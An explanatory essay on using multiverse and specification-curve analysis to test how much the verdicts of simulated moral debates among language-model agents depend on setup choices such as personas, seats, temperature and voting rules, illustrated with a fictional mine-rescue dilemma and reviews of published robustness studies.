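# Multiverse and sensitivity analysis of simulated moral debates

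## Simulated moral debates and the choices behind each verdict

In a simulated moral debate, several copies of a language model (a program that continues a passage of text word by word) discuss what someone ought to do in a hard case, each arguing for a different moral view. After a few rounds the copies vote, and a researcher combines the votes into one answer, the verdict. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) reports two such debates, run with a system named ADEPT. In each, a panel of six chose among four policies for rationing ventilators. The panels included a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results), a deontologist (who judges them by duties and rules) and a disability rights advocate. The same policy won both debates, with four of the six votes each time.

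Before running the debates, Zohny had to choose the panel members, how to describe each member, and how to word the four policies. Zohny also had to choose the model, the format (opening statements, then rebuttals, then a secret ballot), and the rule for turning six ballots into one verdict. Another researcher could have made nearly all of these choices differently without making a mistake. A single debate is therefore one of many that reasonable people might have run, and its verdict may or may not be typical of them.

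An agent is one instance of a language model taking part in a debate, and the base model is the language model that produces the agents' words. Often every agent in a debate has the same base model, so the Kantian and the utilitarian are, in a sense, the same model given different instructions. If that model leans towards one side of a question, every agent may lean the same way. Zohny lists this as a limitation of the ADEPT debates, along with there being only two debates.

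### Why people run them

Interest in simulated moral debates comes partly from philosophy. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that people who do not know which moral theory is right should act as though each plausible theory had sent delegates to an internal parliament, in numbers proportional to their degree of belief in it (from 0 to 1). The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. This parliament is a thought experiment, but language models can simulate something like it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated version whose outcome an AI agent would follow when deciding how to act. Anyone who uses a debate this way wants the verdict in order to act on it.

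Hospital ethics committees might instead want to see how the choice of participants affects a debate, and for this purpose a verdict is informative mainly when compared with other verdicts. In a blog post on ADEPT, the Uehiro Oxford Institute points out that committees already know how much depends on who comes to the meeting, and presents the system as a way to see this happen. When Zohny changed the panel between the two debates, three of the four personas that sat on both panels voted differently the second time, even though the winning policy stayed the same.

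Policymakers could also use simulated debates as a cheap preview of public deliberation, to learn which arguments will come up and which groups might side with each other. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this use with agents modelled on Korean citizens. They concluded that the method is better for finding arguments and perspectives than for standing in for a real public. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) puts agents with different ethical outlooks into discussion groups with students, where the arguments again matter more than how many participants hold each view.

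Groups of models already handle moral questions. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) cites simulated clinics with doctor and patient agents, and systems that divide legal reasoning among several models. It warns that a group's decision could contradict the answer any one of its models would give alone. On this view, group verdicts deserve study even if debate is a poor way to do ethics.

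How much the setup matters depends on how the debate is used. If a rerun would have flipped the vote, that matters little to a student who found a good argument in the debate, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital board that cites "four out of six" as support for a policy.

### From persona to verdict

A simulated moral debate starts with personas, the instructions that tell each agent which moral view to represent. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) prints five in full. The utilitarian looks for the greatest total well-being, counting everyone impartially. The Kantian asks whether one could will the rule behind an act as a law for everybody, and whether the act treats any person merely as a means. The virtue ethicist asks what a person of courage, temperance, justice and practical wisdom would do. The care ethicist attends to concrete relationships and to whoever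 is vulnerable or dependent. The contractualist looks for the option that one could justify to every affected party on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Each persona also lists considerations that the agent may not use as primary reasons. For example, the Kantian may not argue primarily from consequences. Lee and colleagues had the five answer separately, without debate, to find dilemmas on which moral theories disagree.

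The contractualist instruction is the longest of the five, and it relies on a defensible but disputed reading of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under it, the agent must weigh the people who would bear the burdens of inaction together with those who would bear the burdens of action, and must not fall back on a permission to favour one's own concerns. A contractualist who reads Scanlon differently would write a different persona, which could change a vote on a close question.

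Short personas can produce vague and convoluted answers, as *Ethics Training Agents* found when it simply told a model to adopt a deontological perspective. The paper switched to fictional characters. Its care ethicist is a social welfare student who has volunteered in the community, and its deontologist is a philosophy student with a background in political science who often brings up worst-case scenarios. The characters speak more distinctly, but a concern with worst cases isn't inherent to deontology, so a vote based on it partly reflects the character rather than the moral theory. *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, by Liu, Song and colleagues, leaves out moral theories and builds personas from age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality.

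The next choice is seat allocation, or how many agents represent each moral view. Newberry and Ord's parliament gives seats in proportion to credence. In an example from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, someone who puts 40% on utilitarianism, 30% on Kantianism and 30% on virtue ethics would assign delegates in those proportions. Jang and colleagues seat three agents on each side of a policy question. Giving each theory one seat amounts to equal credence in every theory on the list, so even this choice isn't neutral. It also depends on how the list is drawn up, since splitting consequentialism into two varieties would double its votes.

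*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compares two debate formats. In a synchronous debate, all the agents answer at once and read one another's answers before the next round. In a round-robin debate, they answer in sequence, so later speakers see the verdicts already given in that round. Both kinds of debate stop at agreement or after four rounds. The agents had no assigned moral theory. They ran on three different base models and judged who was at fault in everyday quarrels from an online forum. The instructions asked them to change their verdict if necessary, but not merely for the sake of consensus. Another researcher might well omit this instruction. Jang and colleagues instead run exactly three rounds in random speaking order, and every agent reads the whole transcript before it speaks.

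Chance enters with every word. A language model computes a score for each candidate next word, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random. Temperature is the parameter that controls how random the draw is. If word *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*).

If two candidate words have probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and the likelier word's probability approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. Zohny used a temperature of 0.7, and Jang and colleagues used 1 for their debates. The seed is the number that starts the random sampling. Two runs that differ only in their seed can diverge at a single word early on and then follow different lines of argument to the end. Researchers also use "seed" loosely for one repeat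 of the same setup.

After the last round, the researcher collects the agents' positions. The simplest method is a ballot with two options. Jang and colleagues hold one before the debate and after each round, and never show the answers to the other agents. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), one deciding agent hears three peers and then gives a position from 1 to 7, which distinguishes a mild preference from a strong one. A researcher can also ask for credences.

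The aggregation rule turns these votes or credences into one verdict. Suppose three of five agents have a credence of 0.55 that an act is right and the other two have a credence of 0.1. A majority vote approves the act, three to two. The average of the same credences is 0.37, so a rule that follows the average rejects it.

In a more complex example from Newberry and Ord, Kira is choosing dinner with 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has 50% support (the 30% view plus the 20% ban). If she weighs how much is at stake under each theory, she plausibly orders the lentil curry, because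 the theories that condemn the other two dishes condemn them strongly. Her beliefs are the same in all three cases. Newberry and Ord note that voting theory has no agreed best method, and they tentatively prefer a rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so the same ballots can produce different verdicts.

Some software, such as Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, which divides money among charitable projects, lets the user set the credences and then choose among several decision procedures. Other systems replace the vote with a judge. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) presents CHAL, a system in which the researcher sets the adjudicator's ethical framework, making that moral assumption explicit. Rules that look reasonable can still be flawed. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of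 methods for combining moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every party prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must place that option higher.

### The trapped miner

The running example, including all its numbers, is fictional. A mining region has enough money either to rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or to install safety equipment that engineers expect to prevent three deaths over the next ten years. Nobody can say whose deaths those would be.

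Philosophers discuss this kind of choice as a conflict between identified and statistical lives. The nearest published case is in Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. In that case, safety measures would cut the risk of death by almost one percentage point for each of 100 miners, so both options save about one life in expectation. Philosophers disagree even about that version. According to Stefánsson, Johann Frick and Michael Slote are among those who see a moral reason to favour the identified person, while Dan Brock and Michael Otsuka are among those who consider only the expected number of lives saved. In the running example, prevention would save three lives, so an agent that votes for rescue has to accept more deaths in expectation.

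Stefánsson, however, defends rescue in the original case by arguing that an extra chance of survival is worth more, morally, to someone whose chances are poor. To illustrate, he values a chance of survival at its square root. Lifting the trapped miner from 0 to 1 is then worth 1, and lifting 100 miners from 0.80 to 0.81 is worth about 0.56, so rescue wins. In the running example the equipment might lift 100 miners from 0.80 to 0.83, which is worth 100 × (√0.83 − √0.80), or about 1.66, so prevention wins. But the principle does not require the square root. With a fourth root, which favours people with poor chances more heavily, the equipment is worth only about 0.87 and rescue wins again. A careful person could reach either verdict, and there is no established correct answer to check it against.

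Five agents debate the case: a consequentialist, a Kantian, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist and a care ethicist. The consequentialist can open by counting three deaths against one. The contractualist can compare the trapped miner's near-certain death with a three-in-a-hundred risk to any other individual, and ask who has the stronger complaint. The care ethicist would most naturally start with the trapped miner, although the miners who go down tomorrow also depend on the region and have families. None of the five theories determines a vote without further argument, which is partly why the case is worth debating.

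One agent represents each view. The debate lasts three rounds, and each agent speaks once per round. At the end, each agent votes privately for "rescue" or "prevention", and the majority wins. With five voters and two options, a tie is impossible. This description doesn't specify the base model, the speaking order, the temperature, the seed or the framing of the question. For example, the region might have already ordered the equipment, so that rescue means cancelling the order, or a rescue team might be standing by with its fee paid.

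Suppose a simulated debate involves eight design choices, each with two defensible options: the text of the personas, the seat allocation, the speaking order, the number of rounds, the base model, the temperature, the form of the ballot and the aggregation rule. That makes 2⁸ = 256 versions of the same debate, not counting repeats with new seeds. Analysts call such a set of reasonable versions a multiverse, and a researcher who runs the debate once has tested only one of them.

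The reasons in a transcript of that one run might not explain the vote, though a reader would naturally assume they did. Jang and colleagues reran their debates with each agent unable to see what the others wrote, and in five of six base models the groups ended with nearly the same average split as before. So when the five agents in the mining case reach a verdict, it will be fair to ask whether the arguments or the setup produced it.

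## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

A researcher analyzing data has to decide which observations to drop, how to measure each variable and which statistical model to fit. Two careful researchers can make different choices and reach different conclusions from the same data. In multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis, the researcher runs the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Social scientists developed both methods for existing data, but a simulated debate produces new data on every run, which changes what the methods can show.

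### One dataset, many defensible analyses

Much of this literature concerns p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a test of a non-existent effect has a 5% chance of coming out significant. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the chance is usually smaller, but still higher than 5%.

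The economist Edward Leamer wrote about the problem in 1983, in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes his remedy, extreme bounds analysis. The analyst fits a model for every possible combination of control variables (background factors that might distort the relationship of interest) and calls the relationship robust only if it is significant in all of them. This standard is severe, since one nonsignificant result among thousands of models is enough to fail it. In 1997 Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed a milder version, which requires only that a weighted average of the test results be significant.

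The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken gave the problem its best-known name, the garden of forking paths. They pointed out that it arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis without trying to cheat. If slightly different data would have led the researcher to drop different participants or compare different groups, the published test is one of many the researcher might have run, and its p-value does not account for the others. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, observe that researchers can often defend such choices on methodological grounds but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

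### Building a multiverse of datasets

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They demonstrated it on two surveys, with 275 and 502 participants, in which Kristina Durante and colleagues had asked whether women's religious and political attitudes shift with the menstrual cycle. Durante and colleagues concluded that when fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. In the second survey, they also found that social attitudes and preference for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney shifted with fertility in opposite directions for the two groups.

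To get from the questionnaires to a dataset, Durante and colleagues had to sort each woman into a high-fertility or low-fertility group and into a single or partnered group. They also had to decide whom to leave out. Steegen et al. listed five decisions along the way, taking the alternatives where possible from Durante's own other papers, so that nobody could call them far-fetched:

- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options, such as days 7 to 14 or days 9 to 17);
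- how to estimate when a woman's next period will start (three options, one of them possible only in the second survey);
- who counts as single (three options);
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options);
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options).

For the first survey, this gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Some are inconsistent because they use one measure of cycle length to estimate the next period and another to decide whom to exclude. Removing these leaves 120. For the second survey, the same procedure reduces the combinations from 270 to 210. Steegen et al. then built a dataset for each remaining combination and ran the original statistical test on each.

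| Outcome | Published p-value | Datasets | Share with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

For religiosity in the first survey, only 7 of the 120 datasets give a significant result, including the published one. The other p-values are spread almost evenly from 0.05 to 1, roughly as they would be if there were no effect. On its own, the published p-value of 0.012 looks like fairly good evidence.

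The middling rows are harder to interpret, so Steegen et al. looked at which choices went with which results. For social attitudes, the result depended almost entirely on how they classified women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", a questionnaire option that could mean single or partnered. The effect was significant in nearly every dataset when they counted these women as single, was never robust when they counted them as partnered, and varied when they excluded them. A clearer question would have cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 datasets.

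Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, stops them from picking the analysis that gives the nicest result, but they still see the result of only one analysis. Steegen et al. decline to set a threshold above which a finding counts as robust. They suggest averaging the p-values as a rough summary, and otherwise leave readers to argue about which options are better. If the results are evenly split and nobody can give a good argument for one option over another, they think readers should suspend judgement.

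### Drawing the curve and testing it

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed specification-curve analysis at about the same time, publishing a working paper in 2015 and a journal version in 2020. They added a standard way to display the results and a joint test of them all. The figures below come from the working paper.

Their main example is a 2014 study by Kiju Jung and colleagues, who reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal later printed four critical letters. Two objected to how the study handled storms with very high death tolls, one wanted to add a term involving property damage, and the fourth wanted to remove property damage from the model.

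Simonsohn and colleagues begin by listing specifications, which are complete combinations of analytic choices. A specification belongs on the list if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. For example, two specifications that differ only in using the logarithm of *x* + 1 or of *x* + 1.1 would be duplicates. In their hurricane analysis, they varied which extreme storms to drop, whether to rate names from 1 to 11 for femininity or classify them as male or female, what to control for, which type of regression to fit, and whether to look for an effect in all storms or mainly in the more destructive ones. These choices produced 1,728 specifications. If a list is too long to run in full, they recommend running a random sample of a few thousand.

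The analyst then sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and plots them from left to right to form the curve. Under each estimate, a column of dots marks the choices behind it, so a choice that raises the estimate shows up as a cluster of dots towards the right. The hurricane estimates run from 1 fewer death to 12 additional deaths for a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 have the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 are significant. Simonsohn and colleagues note that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 letters reporting no significant effect and 37 replies defending it. Readers also do not need to decide whether the letters are right, because even with the original choice of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice makes the effect non-significant.

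The agreement among 1,704 of the 1,728 specifications, almost 99%, is not strong evidence that feminine names do some harm, and the joint test shows why. Simonsohn and colleagues randomly shuffled the names among the hurricanes and left everything else about each storm unchanged, so any link between names and deaths in the shuffled data is an accident. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets and compared the real curve with the 500 shuffled ones on three statistics: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the majority sign, and the share that have this sign and are also significant.

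The specifications all use nearly the same storms, so if shuffling happens to give the deadliest storms feminine names, most of the 1,728 estimates will be positive. In roughly one shuffle in six, the estimates agreed in sign at least as much as those in the real curve (p = 0.156). At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, which gives p = 0.85 for the third statistic.

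The other two examples come from a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with made-up résumés under distinctively Black or other names. They reported that applicants with Black names got fewer calls back, and that a better résumé helped them less than it helped others. Simonsohn and colleagues tested both findings with 90 specifications, which combined two types of regression, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 measures of résumé quality.

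| Finding | Median estimate | Share with predicted sign | Share with predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine names, more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names, fewer calls | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names, less benefit from a good résumé | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

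They describe the finding about calls as robust, the one about résumé quality as weak, and the one about hurricanes as not robust at all. All 90 specifications agree on the direction of the calls finding, but that agreement alone gives only p = 0.125 because shuffled data often produce unanimity too. The real data differ from the shuffled data in the size of the estimates. Leamer's rule would have rejected the calls finding because five of the 90 specifications are not statistically significant.

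The test makes one assumption, exchangeability, which here means that any hurricane could have received any name. This is not quite true, because naming practice changed in 1979. The supplement to *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) lists that year as a break that some specifications control for. For studies without random assignment, the test generates its comparison data by bootstrapping, a different resampling method. In a simulation in the same supplement, the individual regressions relied on a false assumption and gave false positives more than 40% of the time, while the joint test on the same regressions gave them about 5% of the time.

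No test can show whether the list of specifications was a good one. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists, and that analysts will usually think of something to add after finishing a curve. They want the method to remove the influence of arbitrary choices while preserving theoretical disagreements. The two are awkward to separate in moral debates, because a choice such as how many seats to give the Kantians is partly a moral one.

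### Simulated respondents and machine-made labels

Researchers have since applied these methods to language models. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, studied "silicon samples", in which a model answers survey questions in place of human participants. The first of two studies used 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins had models predict each person's answers, varying the model, its temperature or (for reasoning models) reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information it received, and whether the questions came all together, one questionnaire at a time or one by one. Nine models with their settings made 28 combinations, and testing each with three amounts of demographic information and three question formats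 gave 252 configurations.

Cummins then compared the simulated answers with the real ones in three ways. The first check compared how the simulation ranked participants with their real order. The rank correlations (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 for the first questionnaire and from −0.29 to 0.22 for the second, so even the best configurations did poorly. The second check compared the overall spread of simulated answers with the human spread. On the first questionnaire, the two spreads were on average about four times as far apart as those of two random halves of the human sample. On the second, they were a little over twice as far apart.

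The last check was the correlation between the two questionnaires, which a psychologist might want to estimate from a silicon sample. It was 0.26 among the real people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the configurations, wide enough to support almost any conclusion about how the two attitudes relate. The most accurate configuration, with GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

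Some of this scatter could be noise. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split the human sample in half, one half predicted the other's correlation only slightly better than a typical configuration did (a median error of 0.24 against 0.26). Cummins also generated each configuration's answers only once per participant, so part of the jump between neighbouring temperatures may be chance. To see whether random sampling could explain the whole spread, Cummins looked at the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of zero, where a model's answers vary least from call to call. Their correlations still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the spread, although only repeated runs of the same configuration could measure its share.

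In the second study, Cummins reexamined work by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to reproduce how answers in an American election survey relate to one another. The score is the correlation between the associations found in the human answers and those found in the simulated ones, and the original simulation scored 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. The 53 that produced enough usable answers scored from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A researcher who reported only one configuration could therefore have reached very different conclusions about how well the method works, depending on which one they chose.

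Configurations that did well in one study did not stay good in the other. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information did best in the second study, but in the first it ranked at the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between questionnaires. Choosing the best configuration on half of the participants and testing it on the other half worked fairly well with 500 people, where performance fell from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with 85 people, where the error grew from 0.003 to 0.381.

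In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine use of language models. Social scientists often need to label thousands of texts, for example to record whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and many now use language models for this. Baumann and colleagues had 18 models label the texts in 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might have, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and counted an error whenever the conclusions differed.

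They distinguish several errors. In a Type I error, the model's labels show a significant difference where the human labels show none. A Type II error is the reverse, a missed difference. In a Type S error both sets of labels show a significant difference, but in opposite directions. Their overall measure, the hacking risk, is

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2.

The first rate covers hypotheses with no real difference and the other two cover hypotheses with a real difference, so dividing by two averages over the two groups. The risk was about 31% for the most capable models tested and 50% for the smallest. A risk of 50% is a little better than guessing, since someone who reported "no difference" half the time and otherwise tossed a coin to pick a direction would have a risk of 62.5%. A further error, Type M, concerns only the size of the difference. Even when the model's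 labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

These risks apply to an honest researcher who picks a configuration at random. Baumann and colleagues also examined what a dishonest researcher could do, by checking whether at least one configuration gave a chosen wrong answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one configuration produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures are higher than the 31% because each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and a dishonest researcher needs only one that gives the chosen wrong answer.

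The same distinction matters for debates. Saying that some reasonable setup reverses a verdict is very different from saying that a third of reasonable setups do, and the first claim will be true of many verdicts if the analyst tries enough setups.

Baumann and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of an error was how close a result lay to the 0.05 threshold, where error rates approached 70%. The task accounted for 21% of the explained variation, the model's accuracy for 8% and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. Careful prompting therefore does little to prevent errors on average, although a dishonest researcher can exploit differences between prompts in a particular case. Human labels helped more. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.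 Corrections reduced false positives but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

### From fixed data to new debates

Baumann and colleagues note that their problem arises while researchers generate data, whereas the older problem arises while they analyse it. In the work on fertility and hurricanes, the women's answers and the storms' death tolls never changed. In the labelling study, the texts stayed fixed and the labels were new. In a simulated debate, only the dilemma is fixed, since every change to the setup produces new speeches and votes. Cummins warns against assuming that the results on survey answers carry over to simulations with interacting agents, where different choices probably matter.

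A specification therefore no longer has a single result. Repeating one of the 1,728 hurricane regressions gives the same number again, but repeating a debate with a new seed can give a different verdict. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an analyst runs each of the 256 specifications in the mining case once and that 70% of the debates end in "rescue". This could happen in at least two ways. Every specification might have a 70% chance of ending in rescue, in which case the settings make no difference. Or 70% of the specifications might always end in rescue and the other 30% always in prevention, in which case the settings fully determine the verdict.

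The two cases look the same after one run each. If *p* is a specification's chance of ending in rescue, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

total variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across specifications.

The first part is luck within a specification and the second is the effect of the settings. All 0.21 comes from luck in the first case and from the settings in the second. Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases, because two runs of the same specification agree 58% of the time in the first (0.7² + 0.3²) and always in the second. Fixing the seed makes a debate easier to reproduce but would not help here, because, like preregistration, it commits the analyst to one path without showing the results of the others.

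The shuffling test doesn't transfer directly either. Simonsohn and colleagues could shuffle hurricane names because their hypothesis was about a link between two columns of a table, but rearranging finished transcripts can't produce a debate in which the arguments had no influence. An analyst has to run new debates for that comparison, as Jang and colleagues did when they stopped their agents from reading one another's messages. Shuffling can still test a single setting, such as speaking order. If the consequentialist spoke first in half of the 256 debates and the care ethicist in the other half, the analyst can randomly swap the speaking-order labels between debates that otherwise match, and count how often the shuffled labels give as large a difference in verdicts as the real ones.

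In the hurricane analysis, nearly 99% of the specifications gave results in the same direction, largely because they all used the same storms. Debates that share a base model may produce matching results for a similar reason, so even 200 of them with different speaking orders and ballot forms provide little evidence about what another model would conclude.

Dropping an outlier from the hurricane data changes only the analysis, but rewriting the contractualist's instructions creates a different participant, so a different verdict may be a reasonable answer from a different panel. Cummins and Baumann and colleagues could also compare each configuration with human answers or labels. The mining case has no agreed answer, so a multiverse of debates can show how often the verdict changes but can't provide an error rate.

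Debates also take more computation than regressions. With five agents, three rounds and a ballot, one debate in the mining case takes 20 model calls (15 speeches and 5 votes). Running all 256 specifications once at that length takes 5,120 calls, and running each ten times takes 51,200. Each additional two-way choice doubles the number of calls.

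## Choosing which settings to vary

A setting is any feature of a debate's setup that the analyst can vary, such as the speaking order or the wording of a persona. Before running any debates, the analyst must decide which settings to include in the multiverse and which options to give each one. The survival rate is the share of results in the multiverse that give the same verdict, and a poor choice of settings can move it by tens of percentage points even if no agent changes its mind.

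### When options are interchangeable

A multiverse treats its options as interchangeable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that analysts rarely explain why they think so. They sort decisions into three types:

- **Type E (equivalence):** there is good reason to expect the options to work about equally well and to address the same question. The choice is arbitrary, so all the options go into the multiverse.
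- **Type N (nonequivalence):** some options are better than others, or they address different questions. The analyst drops the worse ones or studies them in a separate analysis.
- **Type U (uncertainty):** the analyst can't tell whether the options are equivalent, or suspects a difference without knowing which option is better. The analyst explores the options separately and looks at how the results differ.

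Options can fail to be equivalent because some measure the thing of interest less well. In a study of teenagers' well-being and digital technology use, Orben and Przybylski used more than 15,000 shortened versions of standard questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad put the reliability (the share of variation in scores that is signal rather than noise) of one full 25-item questionnaire at about 0.80, and that of a single item from it at about 0.14. Options can also address different questions, which often happens when analysts vary the background factors they control for. Or they can differ in precision. In one study of social status and generosity, the sample ranged from 114 to 300 people depending on the rule for excluding participants.

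Including even a few clearly worse options can fill a multiverse with poor specifications. If there are five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better each time, only one specification in 32 (3%) makes the better choice throughout. With three options each, only one in 243 (0.4%) makes the best choice throughout. The median across all specifications then mostly reflects ones that include at least one clearly worse option and should not have been run.

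Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrate this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raises depression with a true effect of 0.20. Four biomarkers measure inflammation, one of them badly. They first combined every option they could think of, which gave 1,216 specifications from 19 ways to use the biomarkers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the effects were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. An analyst who trusted the median would conclude that inflammation has no effect on depression.

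They then sorted the decisions by type, which left two multiverses of six specifications each, based on different assumptions about fatigue. The first assumes that inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, in which case controlling for fatigue distorts the result, so it leaves fatigue out. The second assumes that inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression, so it controls for fatigue to estimate the direct effect of inflammation. All six effects in the first multiverse were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly below 0.20 because the biomarkers are imperfect. In the second, they lay between −0.04 and 0.01, and none was significant. Del Giudice and Gangestad knew that the first assumption was correct because they had generated the data. A real analyst might not know which assumption is correct, but would at least learn that the result depends on it, which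 the median of 0.01 does not show.

In *IPMAN*, Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) describe a similar dispute on a much larger scale. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are not robust. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications had no good justification, for example because they violated the assumptions of regression analysis. The estimates became more stable after Auspurg removed most of these.

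### Sorting the settings of a debate

Some settings in a simulated debate embody a moral or political choice, and changing one of these substantive settings may legitimately change the verdict. Nuisance settings should make no difference to the moral question. If a new seed changes the verdict in the mining case from "rescue" to "prevention", the seed is still a nuisance setting, and the reversal counts against the verdict.

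The seed is the clearest nuisance setting, since there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. Temperature is also a nuisance setting, but only within a range. Zohny's 0.7 and Jang and colleagues' 1 are both reasonable. At much higher temperatures the speeches may stop making sense, which would make those temperatures worse choices. Close to zero, repeats of the same specification produce nearly the same debate, so ten repeats give the analyst little more information than one.

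Speaking order is normally a nuisance setting too, because no moral theory implies that the Kantian should speak before the care ethicist. Five agents can speak in 120 orders. But an analyst simulating a real committee whose chair always opens the discussion should keep the chair first, because the order is then part of the question. Speaking order doesn't apply in the synchronous format that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, where all the agents answer at once. For this reason, Short et al. recommend checking combinations of options as well as single options. For example, a majority vote and a panel of six are each defensible, but together they need a rule for ties.

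The base model is harder to classify. A moral view doesn't deserve more weight just because one company's model favours it, which is a reason to treat the model as a nuisance setting. But a weak model may present the Kantian's case badly, making its verdict less informative than a stronger model's. Unless the analyst has evidence that the models argue roughly equally well, this is a Type U decision, and each model should get its own survival rate.

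Persona wording is a nuisance setting only if the wordings express the same moral view and differ in nothing else that could affect the vote. Debate prompts often combine a role with other instructions. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which concerns when to overrule a majority of agents, the prompts set both each agent's role and how readily it should give way. The "Rigorous Auditor" must not change its answer unless it finds a real logical error in its own reasoning, while the "Intuitive Challenger" is told that confident-sounding arguments can sometimes sway it. If the Kantian in the mining case received the first instruction and the consequentialist the second, the panel might drift towards the Kantian's position because of those instructions rather than the moral views.

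*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a separate instruction to make each turn friendly, neutral or hostile, so that the effect of tone can be seen separately. A moral persona could likewise have separate instructions for doctrine, character, tone and willingness to concede. The analyst could then keep the doctrine fixed while varying the rest.

### Are seats and voting rules moral choices?

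One argument for treating seat allocation as substantive is that seats represent credence in Newberry and Ord's parliament. In an invented example, the consequentialist, the Kantian and the contractualist vote for prevention, while the virtue ethicist and the care ethicist vote for rescue, so prevention wins 3–2. If virtue ethics and care ethics each get a second seat, and the new agents vote like their colleagues, rescue wins 4–3, although nobody has changed position. Each of these two theories now has 29% of the seats instead of 20%, and someone who finds them more plausible than the others could regard the second verdict as the right one given their own credences.

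Choosing an aggregation rule can also involve a moral judgment, because averaging credences lets a confident minority outweigh a less confident majority. Running more debates can't settle whether stronger conviction should count for more, which is a question for ethics and political theory.

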